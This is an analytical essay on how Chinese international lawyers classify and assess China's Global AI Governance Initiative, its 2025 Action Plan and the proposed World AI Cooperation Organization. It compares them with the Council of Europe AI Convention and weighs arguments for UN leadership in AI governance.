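# Chinese international lawyers on the Global AI Governance Initiative, the 2025 Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

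## The Chinese initiatives and the lawyers who interpret them

The Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative) is China's short statement of principles on how states should develop and regulate artificial intelligence. President Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October 2023 in his opening speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, the summit of China's overseas infrastructure programme (Backer 2024, *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance*). On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China released a longer text, the Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan), and proposed a new intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

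Much of what Chinese international lawyers have written about AI concerns whether a text is legally binding. Hard law is binding and consists chiefly of treaties and custom, which arises when states consistently follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it. The main example in AI is the European AI Convention, the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Soft law guides states, but a state that ignores it breaches no legal obligation. One example is UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which 193 member states adopted by consensus. Shen and Wu (2025), in *人工智能治理需要什么样的国际条约?* ("What Kind of International Treaty Does AI Governance Need?"), report 634 soft-law documents on AI worldwide by 2021, more than 500 of them from 2017 to 2019.

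A treaty usually binds a signatory only once the signatory ratifies it, meaning that it agrees to be bound. Eleven parties had signed the European AI Convention when Shen and Wu wrote, but it enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it and another three months have passed.

Sovereign equality is the UN Charter principle that all states have the same legal standing, whatever their size or power. It is why Tuvalu and China each have one vote in the General Assembly. Chinese officials take the principle further. At the UN in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu tied it to equal participation, equal decision-making and "equal benefits" in AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). Equal benefits do not follow from equal legal standing, so a lawyer would want another legal basis for them.

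### The text of the Initiative

The Initiative consists of a preamble and eleven proposals. The foreign ministry issued it in Chinese and English, and the two versions differ at several legally significant points.

Under the second proposal, suppliers of AI products and services to other countries should respect the receiving country's sovereignty and, in the English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, "strictly abide by" its laws. The ministry's Chinese original, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, adds that suppliers should accept that country's legal jurisdiction, a phrase the translators left out. Without that phrase, a company could obey the country's laws but still deny that its courts may judge it.

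In the same proposal, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order. This goes beyond international law's existing ban on intervention in another state's affairs. *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动* (Shen and Chenxu, 2025), an article on how international and domestic AI law shape each other, describes the traditional ban as one on coercive or dictatorial interference. An AI-written rumour campaign that only persuades people would probably not break the traditional rule, but the Initiative's wording clearly covers it. The article also cites a proposal by the cyber strategist Michael Fischerkeller to replace coercion with a looser test of "exploitation" in digital cases.

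The third proposal concerns international law itself. The English phrase is "respect the relevant international laws", but the Chinese means "comply with applicable international law", which is a stronger demand. Even so, "applicable" leaves much open, because a treaty applies only to the states that have joined it, and the drafters named no treaty. They also asked all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible with military AI, without prohibiting anything specific.

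Neither version contains the phrase "human rights". The nearest wording is "the rights and interests of humanity", in the first proposal. Shen and Chenxu nonetheless list human-rights protection among the points on which the Initiative overlaps with the European AI Convention. Their reading is generous but has some basis, because other proposals cover personal privacy and discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and gender.

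The English translation of the fourth proposal, on the right to develop AI, is again weaker than the Chinese text. In English, all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", regardless of size, strength or social system, whereas in Chinese they have those rights. The significance of this claim depends on the kind of right. If it is a freedom, states already have it, since no general rule of international law forbids them to build AI. If it is a claim against other states for access to chips or code, or at least not to be cut off from them, those states must have a matching duty, and the drafters identified neither the duty nor its legal source.

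The sentences that follow come closest to supplying one. China opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI, and it opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN term for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council. The drafters named no country, but American export controls are the obvious target. Shen and Chenxu describe how the United States set up a process in 2018 for controlling "emerging and foundational technologies" and then brought AI within its scope. Here the Chinese text is weaker than the English, because it opposes only "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries or cutting the supply chain, and the translators dropped the adverb both times. A government that restricts exports on declared security grounds will deny malice, and China could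 defend its own controls that way as easily as Washington could.

The eleventh proposal calls for a larger voice for developing countries, for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", and for assistance to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. It ends with China's support for discussions "within the United Nations framework" on establishing an international institution to govern AI. The wording places the discussions within that framework but leaves open whether the institution itself would have to be a UN body. That question mattered little in 2023 but mattered more after China proposed its own organization.

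Most of the remaining proposals are regulatory and cover testing by risk level, ethics review, and technology that helps to govern AI. One calls for "consensus-based decision-making" with full respect for differences between national policies. Under consensus, any participating state can hold up a decision. China has not revised the text since. In November 2025 China (2025) submitted the Initiative again, as its contribution to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

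### The Action Plan and the proposal for an organization

The Action Plan is closer to a work programme. Four days after the conference published it, China's representative sent it to the Secretary-General with a letter, the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025). The UN circulated the plan as General Assembly document A/79/980, which does not mean that the Assembly approved it.

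China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has thirteen points. The first three call on governments, companies and citizens to cooperate, to "reduce and remove technology barriers", and to spread AI through industry, health care, education and farming. Point 4 covers clean power, networks, data centres and help for the Global South in getting access to AI. Point 5 promotes open-source communities but limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, a term it does not define. Point 6 backs the "lawful, orderly and free flow of data", wording that suits governments with strict data-export rules as well as those with none. Point 7 proposes joint standards for the energy and water that AI consumes.

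Point 8 assigns technical standards to existing bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization. Under point 9, public services should adopt reliable AI early and assess its safety regularly. Point 10, the safety clause, calls for risk testing, shared information on threats, emergency response and systems for tracing AI services. Point 13 invites companies, think tanks and international forums to build platforms for dialogue.

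Points 11 and 12 of the 2025 Action Plan matter most to international lawyers. Point 11 makes the UN "the main channel" and calls for a multilateral system based on compliance with international law and respect for sovereignty and "developmental differences". It ties the plan to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, and supports two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Point 12 makes the Initiative's general promise of assistance more specific. It calls on leading AI countries to help developing ones through shared infrastructure, joint laboratories, mutual recognition of safety assessments, training, matching of suppliers with buyers, and jointly built datasets.

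The Action Plan phrases all of this as encouragement ("we need to", "we support", "we encourage"). It names no sums of money, sets no deadlines and creates no body to check what anyone has done. It does not mention the grievances of 2023 (unilateral coercive measures, exclusive groups and obstruction), nor does it mention military AI. The English and Chinese texts also differ slightly. The English calls AI "an international public good", while the Chinese, which Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025) reprints, says it "can also be" one.

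WAICO is missing from the Action Plan too, although Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at the opening ceremony of the same conference (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Li described AI governance as fragmented and called for more coordination between countries, according to Reuters' *China proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025). China Daily (2025) also reported that the government was then "tentatively considering" Shanghai for the headquarters, and that Ma Zhaoxu presented the proposal as a way of practising multilateralism. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding treaty, according to the notice of the signing ceremony from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

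### Who the writers are

Shen Wei (沈伟), a professor at the KoGuan Law School of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is the most productive of the university international lawyers. He often writes with doctoral students, including Chenxu Anli and Wu Bingxuan. Before the Initiative, in *数字经济背景下的人工智能国际法规制*, Shen and Zhao (2022) described the international regulation of AI as immature and made up mostly of soft law. In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, Shen (2026) discussed the problem that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it does.

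Huang Jianyun, a postdoctoral researcher at Sun Yat-sen University's law school, argues for a treaty-based WAICO in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). The post appeared eight days after the signing ceremony but still treats the organization as something to be designed. Jiang He is another international lawyer in this debate who works at a university.

In 2024 Ma Xinmin was Legal Adviser to China's foreign ministry and head of its Department of Treaty and Law. The ministry now lists Qi Dahai as head of the department. The International Court of Justice also identifies Ma as a member of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law.

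In a 2024 speech that Geopolitechs translated in *Legal adviser of China's foreign ministry*, Ma called the principles of the UN Charter the foundation for governing AI and gave a guiding role to human rights law, which the Initiative does not mention by name. Ma listed four contests that governance has to balance: over who leads it, over regulatory ideas, between data sovereignty and data sharing, and among development, national security and human rights. Geopolitechs translates these as "battles" and finds a "battle mindset" in them, but the Chinese word (之争) can equally mean disputes, so some of the belligerence comes from the translation. The speech is good evidence of what the ministry thought in 2024 but weaker evidence of what independent scholars think.

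Ma spoke at the annual conference of the Chinese Society of International Law, the field's national association. The ministry regularly takes part. Ma gave another keynote in 2025, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) reported in *Director-General of the Department of Treaty and Law of the Foreign Ministry*, and Qi gave one in Shanghai in April 2026, according to a 2026 ministry notice of the same title.

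Policy and international-relations scholars have also written a good deal about these texts, and readers outside China may well find their work first. Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, discusses the Initiative with two international-relations professors in *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, an interview that appears in Tracking People's Daily. *China's vision for global AI governance*, by Xue's vice dean, Xiao (2026), treats the Initiative as the normative foundation and the Action Plan as the step that puts it into practice. Chen Zhimin, an international-relations professor at Fudan University who directs the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance there, wrote *Leading Inclusive and Benevolent Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These scholars explain what China wants and why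 cooperation is hard, but they do not ask what makes a rule binding, so their work can only provide context for the legal scholarship.

However, the legal scholarship is not fully separate from the policy commentary. Backer reproduces five Chinese commentaries on the Initiative, none by an author with a post at a law school. One is by Fei Yanying, a professor of public administration, and Zhao Kai, a doctoral student in a school of Marxism. Shen and Chenxu cite it to support their statement that the Initiative has made an important contribution to a new order of international AI law. The same claim in a law article and a policy essay may therefore reflect a single opinion.

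The lawyers also publish outside law journals. Shen's articles appeared in *Academic Monthly* (学术月刊), *Deutschland-Studien* (德国研究) and the journal of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, all of which cover much more than law. The articles' footnotes cite the specialist legal literature, in particular the *Chinese Review of International Law* (国际法研究), the *Wuhan University International Law Review* (武大国际法评论) and the *Global Law Review* (环球法律评论).

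Some authors disclose state support. Both of Shen's 2025 articles came out of a major National Social Science Fund project on American unilateral sanctions against China, a kind of measure that the Initiative opposes. *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* (Zhang, 2024), a non-legal article on China's global initiatives, acknowledges an Education Ministry grant. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan reports strong support from the Shanghai government and describes the university as committed to "serving national strategies". Tsinghua's institute wrote its draft paper on China's approach, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, jointly with a company, Alibaba. A grant is a reason to check an argument against the texts, especially where the author praises the Initiative, but it does not make the argument wrong, and state funds pay for legal research in many countries.

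The small number of accessible articles is a bigger problem than the funding. A handful of articles, several by one professor with different co-authors, cannot represent a discipline that has its own national society and several specialist journals. If those articles contain little criticism of the Initiative, it may be because Chinese international lawyers agree with it, because they are cautious, or only because critical articles are harder to obtain.

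## How Chinese international lawyers classify the Initiative and the Action Plan

The lawyers in this debate argue that the Initiative belongs to a growing body of soft law on AI, and that soft law can turn into binding rules. None of them argues that the Initiative binds other states. If their argument is right, the Initiative is an early contribution to international law rather than simply Chinese policy.

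### Ma Xinmin's speech

Ma's speech of May 2024 comes closest to an official classification. In Geopolitechs' translation, Ma describes layers of law with the UN Charter at the base. Directly above it are two specialised branches, humanitarian law (the rules for armed conflict) and human rights law, followed by regional treaties and soft law. As examples of the last two, Ma mentions the European AI Convention, then still a draft, as possibly the first treaty on AI, and the growing number of texts from the General Assembly, UN agencies and other intergovernmental organizations.

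The order runs from general to specific and does not rank the rules by legal force, since a ratified regional treaty binds its parties as firmly as a human rights treaty does. The order also means that AI is already subject to law. For example, a state that lets software choose targets has duties under humanitarian law now, even if no AI treaty is ever concluded.

Ma does not mention the Initiative in this passage. The soft law Ma lists comes from international organizations, whereas a single government wrote the Initiative, so it is unclear whether Ma would have put it in the same group.

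Geopolitechs assigns sides to the four contests at the end of the passage. It reads the contest over leadership as a struggle between the United States and China, or West and East, and connects the contest among development, security and human rights with American export controls. These are plausible guesses, but Ma names no country there. Geopolitechs also finds a "battle mindset" in the noun *zhi zheng*. Ma's verb counts against this reading, because the Chinese sentence calls for balancing the four contests and handling them well (平衡处理好), which would be odd wording for a battle.

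### Where Shen Wei places the Initiative

Writing in 2022, before the Initiative, Shen and Zhao found that there was no multilateral treaty on AI and that most existing binding rules covered it only indirectly, through rules on other subjects such as data or trade. Even a binding treaty could contain a soft clause. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Singapore, New Zealand and Chile has an article on AI, but it only obliges the parties to "endeavor to" promote ethical frameworks.

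Shen and Zhao thought little of the soft law either. The Stockholm Declaration of 1972 and the Rio Declaration of 1992 were not binding but shaped later environmental law, whereas the AI texts of 2022 mostly restated ethical principles and offered no roadmap. Shen and Zhao expected more from what the lawyer Thomas Burri calls "supersoft law", industry standards that have no formal force but that companies have strong reasons to follow. They also wanted a concept of "AI sovereignty" that would loosen state borders to suit a borderless technology. A year later the Initiative used sovereignty for nearly the opposite purpose, to subject foreign suppliers to local law.

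By 2025 Shen and Wu had placed the Initiative in what they call a "matrix" of international soft law, alongside UNESCO's Recommendation, the Global Digital Compact, the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit, and General Assembly resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal on AI capacity building from July 2024. But states negotiated and adopted most of these texts together, while China wrote the Initiative alone. A non-binding text gets most of its weight from acceptance by other states, which the term "matrix" does not measure.

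Shen and Wu are also careless with the Initiative's text. They describe fifteen articles, although the Initiative has eleven proposals. Their footnote for this description cites resolution 78/311, so they may have summarised the wrong document. They report that the resolution passed with 143 votes, while Shen and Chenxu report that it passed by consensus, with more than 140 countries as co-sponsors.

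Shen and Chenxu instead treat the Initiative as an example of domestic law becoming international, and write that China used it to declare its principles "in the form of domestic law" (以国内法的形式). But two pages later they write that the rules the Initiative shares with the Global Digital Compact and the European AI Convention are not yet in China's domestic law. The later statement is better, because the Initiative is a foreign-ministry text, not a statute.

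The articles also classify EU legislation differently. Shen and Zhao list it under soft law, including the EU's data protection regulation, which is binding. Shen and Wu call it regional international law or supranational law, and Shen and Chenxu count it as domestic law. The two later labels are defensible, since EU legislation rests on treaties but operates much like a national statute. The differences matter because the claim that domestic law is shaping international law depends on how one separates the two.

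None of the three articles classifies the Action Plan. Two of them predate it, and Shen and Chenxu mention only the proposal for WAICO. By the articles' standards, the Plan would be soft law at most, and its circulation as a UN document does not change that. A state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 about France's promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests. The Action Plan mostly encourages all countries to act, which shows no such intention.

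### The case against the European AI Convention

Shen and Wu compare the Convention with an ideal AI treaty, which would have clear duties, enforcement, detailed rules and worldwide membership. They find faults in the Convention's form, drafting and participation.

On form, they complain that the Convention is thin. It has 36 articles, but the chapters they consider most important, on general obligations and on remedies, have only two each. It sets no penalties. They also object that it exempts national security and does not bind private companies.

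The number of articles proves little. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer has 21, and the Montreal Protocol added hard limits two years later. The European AI Convention is also a framework, and its preamble provides for further instruments. The other objections are partly right. A party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The Convention does not cover national defence at all. Each party must also address the risks from private companies, either by applying the Convention's duties to them or by taking other suitable measures. Shen and Wu note that by the end of 2024 only Norway had chosen to apply the Convention's duties to companies.

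On drafting, Shen and Wu argue that the Convention has neither the detail of industry standards nor the force of a good treaty. They count seven principles in it, against thirteen in the Global Digital Compact, and object in particular that it omits support for developing countries. It does omit this, which matters a good deal to states that import most of their AI. However, they are wrong that the Convention leaves out generative AI. Its definition of an AI system covers systems that produce "content", and Article 8 expressly addresses identifying AI-generated content.

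A bigger problem is that, later in the same article, Shen and Wu describe the Convention's risk regulation as too comprehensive for China's growing AI industry, citing a protest by more than 150 European technology companies against Europe's regulatory model. A treaty without penalties, which they also call superficial, seems unlikely to hold back an industry. The strictness they describe is mainly that of the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

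They call the Convention largely a copy of the Act and a way to strengthen the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to countries that never voted on them. European officials have encouraged this reading. Eunews reported that when the Convention opened for signature in September 2024, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the AI Act "goes global". In its declarations on ratifying, published in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, the EU also named the Act among the laws through which it will carry out the Convention. But Article 6 of the Convention lets each party apply the principles in a way that suits its own legal system, so Japan could ratify without adopting the Act's risk categories or its fines.

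Shen and Wu object that most developing countries were not among the Convention's eleven signatories, which they describe as a small club of the United States and its allies. They warn that this could provoke a rival treaty among countries of the Global South, led by China. Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They write that no state outside the Council of Europe had signed, although their own list includes the United States and Israel. They also complain that Apple, Nvidia and Meta had not signed, but companies cannot sign a treaty. Shen and Wu have probably confused the Convention with the AI Pact, the EU's set of voluntary pledges for companies.

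Shen and Chenxu criticize the Convention more sharply, calling it a "weak treaty", little more than an upgraded initiative, because so many of its duties are qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate". This is fair for some articles. Article 13, for instance, merely calls on parties to allow supervised testing of new systems. But most of the principles oblige each party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a party that did nothing would be in breach, although the Convention leaves open how much a party has to do.

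### Why they want both soft law and treaties

Shen and Wu want China to keep producing soft law while it takes part in treaty-making, and Shen and Chenxu agree. This is partly because treaties take years, while governments can issue and revise soft law much faster. Companies and research institutes can also help write soft law. Treaties are still necessary because only they distribute legal duties and allow some enforcement.

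Another reason, which the lawyers state openly, is influence. Shen and Wu want China to use initiatives to spread its "voice" and shape the position of the global majority before binding rules exist. Shen and Chenxu describe the Initiative as part of a "diffusion first" approach (扩散优先), in which China brings its AI technology to developing economies before specific international rules take shape. A country that already depends on Chinese systems has less freedom when negotiations over those rules begin.

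For treaties, Shen and Wu suggest starting with agreements China has already joined, such as the e-commerce chapter of the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement. They also suggest copying the AI clauses of digital trade agreements into deals with other developing countries. In their comparative study *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance* (2026), Sun and Yusufu, law scholars in Wuhan and Xinjiang, likewise see differences between national standards as an obstacle to cooperation.

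Shen and Wu recommend a strategy that relies on soft law on AI becoming binding, but their evidence that this happens is weak. Their best example is the European AI Convention. They criticise this treaty, but by their own account it turned scattered principles from earlier declarations into treaty articles.

The evidence for Chinese influence is weaker. Shen and Chenxu point out that the Global Digital Compact shares principles with the Initiative, such as inclusiveness and non-discrimination, and conclude that Chinese ideas have already affected international AI law. But similar principles appeared in the OECD's 2019 recommendation and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, before the Initiative existed. To show influence, they would need drafts or negotiating records showing that Chinese wording entered the text. Resolution 78/311 is better evidence because China proposed it.

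### How one clause could become law

The Initiative's clause on obeying the receiving country's law and accepting its jurisdiction is a good test of the theory. Suppose a Chinese company offers a medical chatbot in Kenya. Kenya can already apply its law to services on its territory, so the clause adds nothing to its powers. The difficulty comes when the company has no office or assets there and ignores a Kenyan court.

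China could solve much of this with a domestic rule that penalises Chinese suppliers for breaking the law of the countries they serve. Shen and Chenxu recommend putting internationally shared principles into the general provisions of a future Chinese AI law. That might not be enough, because general provisions guide how a statute is interpreted and usually carry no penalty. China's 2023 measures on generative AI would not help, since they do not apply to a company that offers nothing to the public in China. A Kenyan order to hand over data could also conflict with China's restrictions on data exports.

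A General Assembly resolution would give the clause a wider audience. Shen and Chenxu trace this path from the Initiative to resolution 78/311. However, Shen and Chenxu, like Shen and Wu, say the resolution preserved broad principles, such as people-centred AI, fairness and openness, and neither article lists the host-law clause among them. A sponsor that wants consensus has good reason to leave out clauses that other states would dispute. Even if the clause were included, the resolution would only recommend it.

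The clause could also become customary international law. Shen and Chenxu consider the theory of "instant" custom, which does not require long practice, but conclude that AI rules do not qualify even under this theory because states do not yet share the conviction that they are legally binding.

In a treaty, each party could promise to make its companies obey host-country law. Some states would hesitate because the host's law might itself be unlawful. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade treaty, restricts governments from forcing companies to disclose source code. A host country that broke this rule could hardly insist that its trading partners help enforce the demand. Other governments might order a supplier to censor users or identify dissidents, and a state with human rights obligations could not safely promise that its companies would obey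 every such order. Negotiators would then add "as appropriate" or "endeavour to", the kind of wording that Shen and Chenxu criticise in the European AI Convention. Enough states would also have to ratify the treaty.

Shen and Chenxu also propose a shorter route through the World Trade Organization. Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade pushes members to base their technical regulations on international standards, so a voluntary AI standard can acquire legal force through national law. This works best for things like testing methods. The agreement covers goods, but Shen and Zhao noted in 2022 that countries could not agree whether a self-driving system is a good or a service. The Kenyan chatbot looks like a service, and a duty to obey local law is not a technical standard in any case.

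### Participation and rights

The Convention has gained signatories since Shen and Wu wrote. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025 (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), and there were 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

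The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Ratification by the EU counts only towards the five, because the EU is not a member. The Dutch Treaty Database shows no date of entry into force for the EU, so the Convention apparently did not yet bind even the EU in mid-June 2026.

Twenty-one is still a small number, although it understates the Convention's reach because the EU, with its 27 member states, counts as one. Shen and Wu's criticism therefore has some merit, particularly about who wrote the text. By their account, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined the negotiations along with the Council's members and observers. China did not take part, nor did any African or South Asian state.

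The same criticism applies more strongly to the Initiative and the Action Plan. One government wrote both, and neither is open for other states to sign. Resolution 78/311 has much broader support, with consensus and more than 140 co-sponsors, but it imposes no duties. The WAICO Agreement is a fairer comparison with the Convention because both are treaties. It had 29 signatories on the first day, more than the Convention's 21 after 21 months, but still fewer than one in six UN members. Any argument that the Convention's membership is too limited for a global treaty would therefore also apply to the WAICO Agreement.

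The best argument for the Convention is what it offers individuals. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, reproduced the official case for it in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024): the treaty is binding, covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, and is open to countries outside Europe. Under Article 14, someone who loses a disability benefit because of a software assessment should be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to a competent authority. The Initiative supports privacy and opposes discrimination, but gives that person no procedure to use. Its protection of sovereignty does not help when the person's own government runs the software.

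Shen and Chenxu worry that governments may use vague ideas of human rights and the rule of law to restrict foreign competitors. This can happen, but their examples are national restrictions on trade and investment, and the Convention's chapters on rights and remedies contain no trade sanctions. Article 14 has a more serious limit. It requires a party to provide remedies only as far as its existing international obligations require them, so a state that has accepted few human rights treaties would owe its people little.

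## The arguments for United Nations leadership and capacity building

Several Chinese authors each supply part of the case for UN leadership on AI. Put together, the parts make this argument:

1. AI's effects cross borders, so no state can regulate them alone.
2. International rules on AI are legitimate only if states take part in making them as equals.
3. The UN is the most inclusive forum in which states can do so.
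4. The UN should therefore lead.

The first premise is that some AI problems lie beyond the jurisdiction of any one state. Feng Shuai and Zhang Tianyu of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies list data flows, biased algorithms, cyber threats and autonomous weapons as such problems, in a journal that the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) launched in June 2026. In *国际贸易法视域下的人工智能规制* ("AI Regulation from the Perspective of International Trade Law"), Dai Yihan (2023), a trade lawyer at East China University of Political Science and Law, describes three ways AI can cross borders. Data can travel to a system abroad, an algorithm can travel to the data, or people in one country can use predictions that a system made in another.

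This premise supports cooperation, but not UN leadership in particular. Feng and Zhang want many bodies to share the work, including the OECD, the G7, the G20 and technical standards organizations. Dai's examples support more local regulation. Volvo trained its self-driving cars in Sweden to avoid animals such as moose, but the cars failed to avoid kangaroos in Australian road tests. Dai concludes that governments have good reason to regulate imported AI and that the trading system should respect local values.

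Jiang He and Chen Ying (2025) supply the second premise in *国际组织软法创制的机理、正当性及变革进路*, an article on how international organizations make soft law in general, not on AI. In their view, a treaty gets its authority from the consent of states. Soft law lacks that consent, so its authority has to come from fair procedure and persuasive content. They think a plenary assembly has a strong claim to fairness because large and small states take part in it as equals.

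The third premise comes from Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank. Li calls the UN framework the "most universal, representative, and authoritative platform", but does not call it the only one. UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) also belong to the UN system and have about as many members as the General Assembly. "UN leadership" could therefore mean leadership by diplomats at the General Assembly in New York or by engineers at the ITU in Geneva, who would probably write very different rules.

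The conclusion also assumes that the states with the most advanced AI will cooperate. Wide membership is a good reason to let the UN adopt rules meant for everyone, but it gives the UN no power over the few governments and companies that build the strongest systems. Li seems to recognise this, and recommends using "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms".

China's official support for the UN became firmer after the Initiative, which backed only discussions within the UN framework. The World AI Conference issued the Shanghai Declaration in July 2024, and China later submitted it to the UN. The Declaration supports the UN as "the main channel", a phrase the Action Plan repeats.

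### What the UN can decide

The General Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN's own organization and budget, but it can generally only recommend how states should behave. This distinction explains most of what the UN's AI instruments can and cannot do.

China's resolution 78/311 on AI capacity building is a recommendation. It gives governments and UN agencies a common text to cite when they ask for money or plan a programme.

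The Global Digital Compact has much the same legal status but covers a wider range of subjects, from internet access and data to AI. In it, states agreed on objectives and made a political commitment to a scientific panel and a global dialogue. It has no enforcement mechanism and excludes military AI.

In 2025, the General Assembly used Resolution 79/325 to create a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts and gives independent scientific assessments, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026). The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings. Neither body can make rules for states. If the panel found a type of model dangerous, governments could discuss the finding at the Dialogue, but none would have to restrict the model.

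Yao says these developments consolidate the UN's position as the principal channel for global governance. They show that the UN now has permanent forums for discussing AI, but they are weaker evidence that it has authority. If it did, governments would change their behaviour because of what the panel or the Dialogue concluded.

### The reply that resolutions can become law

Jiang and Chen accept that General Assembly resolutions usually lack binding force, but they think that objecting to a system built on resolutions for this reason overlooks how international law develops.

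They point to declarations that later led to treaties. The Assembly adopted a declaration against racial discrimination in 1963, and a convention followed in 1965. The convention on the rights of the child came thirty years after the 1959 declaration. Jiang and Chen attribute the difference to how urgent the subject seemed and how far states agreed on the values involved. A resolution can also serve as evidence of existing custom. The International Court of Justice treated the Assembly's 1960 declaration on decolonisation this way in its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Islands.

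For this second route, Jiang and Chen cite a test from Judge Schwebel's dissent in the 1996 nuclear weapons case. Under it, a resolution can declare international law if its content matches what states do and a highly representative body adopted it by consensus. Resolution 78/311 easily meets the second condition but probably fails the first, because states do not generally share advanced AI technology and the leading states restrict access to some of it. The treaty route remains open, but the resolution would be only a starting point for it.

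Jiang and Chen also argue that states follow soft law when they regard it as legitimate. This is plausible for rules that require little sacrifice, such as a common format for weather data, but less plausible for a recommendation to give away something a government considers a strategic asset.

### Autonomous weapons and the Digital Compact

Xu Peixi directs a centre on cyberspace governance at the Communication University of China. To see what the UN can achieve, Xu compares its talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, with its negotiation of the Digital Compact.

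The weapons talks began after a 2013 decision by the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Three informal expert meetings followed, and a formal group of governmental experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapon systems and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

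Xu describes how states have continued to disagree sharply on almost everything else. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, wanted a binding treaty. The United States argued in 2018 that existing law was enough and that smarter weapons could spare civilians. Russia warned against settling a definition too early.

In 2018 China doubted that autonomous weapons could distinguish soldiers from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate. In 2022 it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" systems and regulating the rest. To count as unacceptable, a system would need at least five features: being lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve. The proposal would prohibit very little, because any weapon that could be switched off would fall outside the ban.

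The Compact went much faster. The UN declaration that led to it came in September 2020, and the Compact was adopted by consensus in September 2024. Xu's best evidence is how the description of the UN's role in AI governance changed between drafts. The first published text, the "zero draft" of April 2024, recognised the UN's "central role". The wording became "a vital role" in May, "a critical role" in June, and "an important role" from the third draft onwards.

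Xu reads the final wording as a compromise that leaned clearly towards the Global South, because the United States wanted the UN to have little or no role. The developing countries gained a good deal compared with the American position, but they lost ground in three successive drafts compared with the zero draft, which by Xu's account fully reproduced their own position. The drafts show what changed but not which government asked for each change.

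Despite the "consensus", states also raised objections in the last stage. Under the silence procedure, a text passes if no state objects within a set time, here 72 hours. Australia and others objected to the third draft over data flows and AI governance. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, then objected to the fourth because they found its human rights language too broad. The AI wording stayed the same from the third draft to the fifth, so neither objection restored the UN's "central role" to the text.

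Xu reasonably warns against judging the two processes by the same standard, since weapons affect national survival and the Compact deals mostly with development. Still, the comparison suggests that the UN reaches agreement on AI quickly when the text requires little of powerful states.

It also shows that China does not always prefer the most universal forum. According to Xu, China considers the weapons convention the most appropriate place for these talks, although the General Assembly has also taken up the subject. The convention has a little over 120 parties, compared with the Assembly's 193 members. It also works by consensus, so any military power can block a result. If the UN should lead because it is universal, the Assembly is the better forum for these talks too. Xu does not discuss this difficulty.

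### Is the UN too slow?

Thirteen years of weapons talks have produced no treaty, which is a serious problem when the technology changes every few months. Li similarly argues that international bodies in general still move gradually and by consensus while AI spreads quickly.

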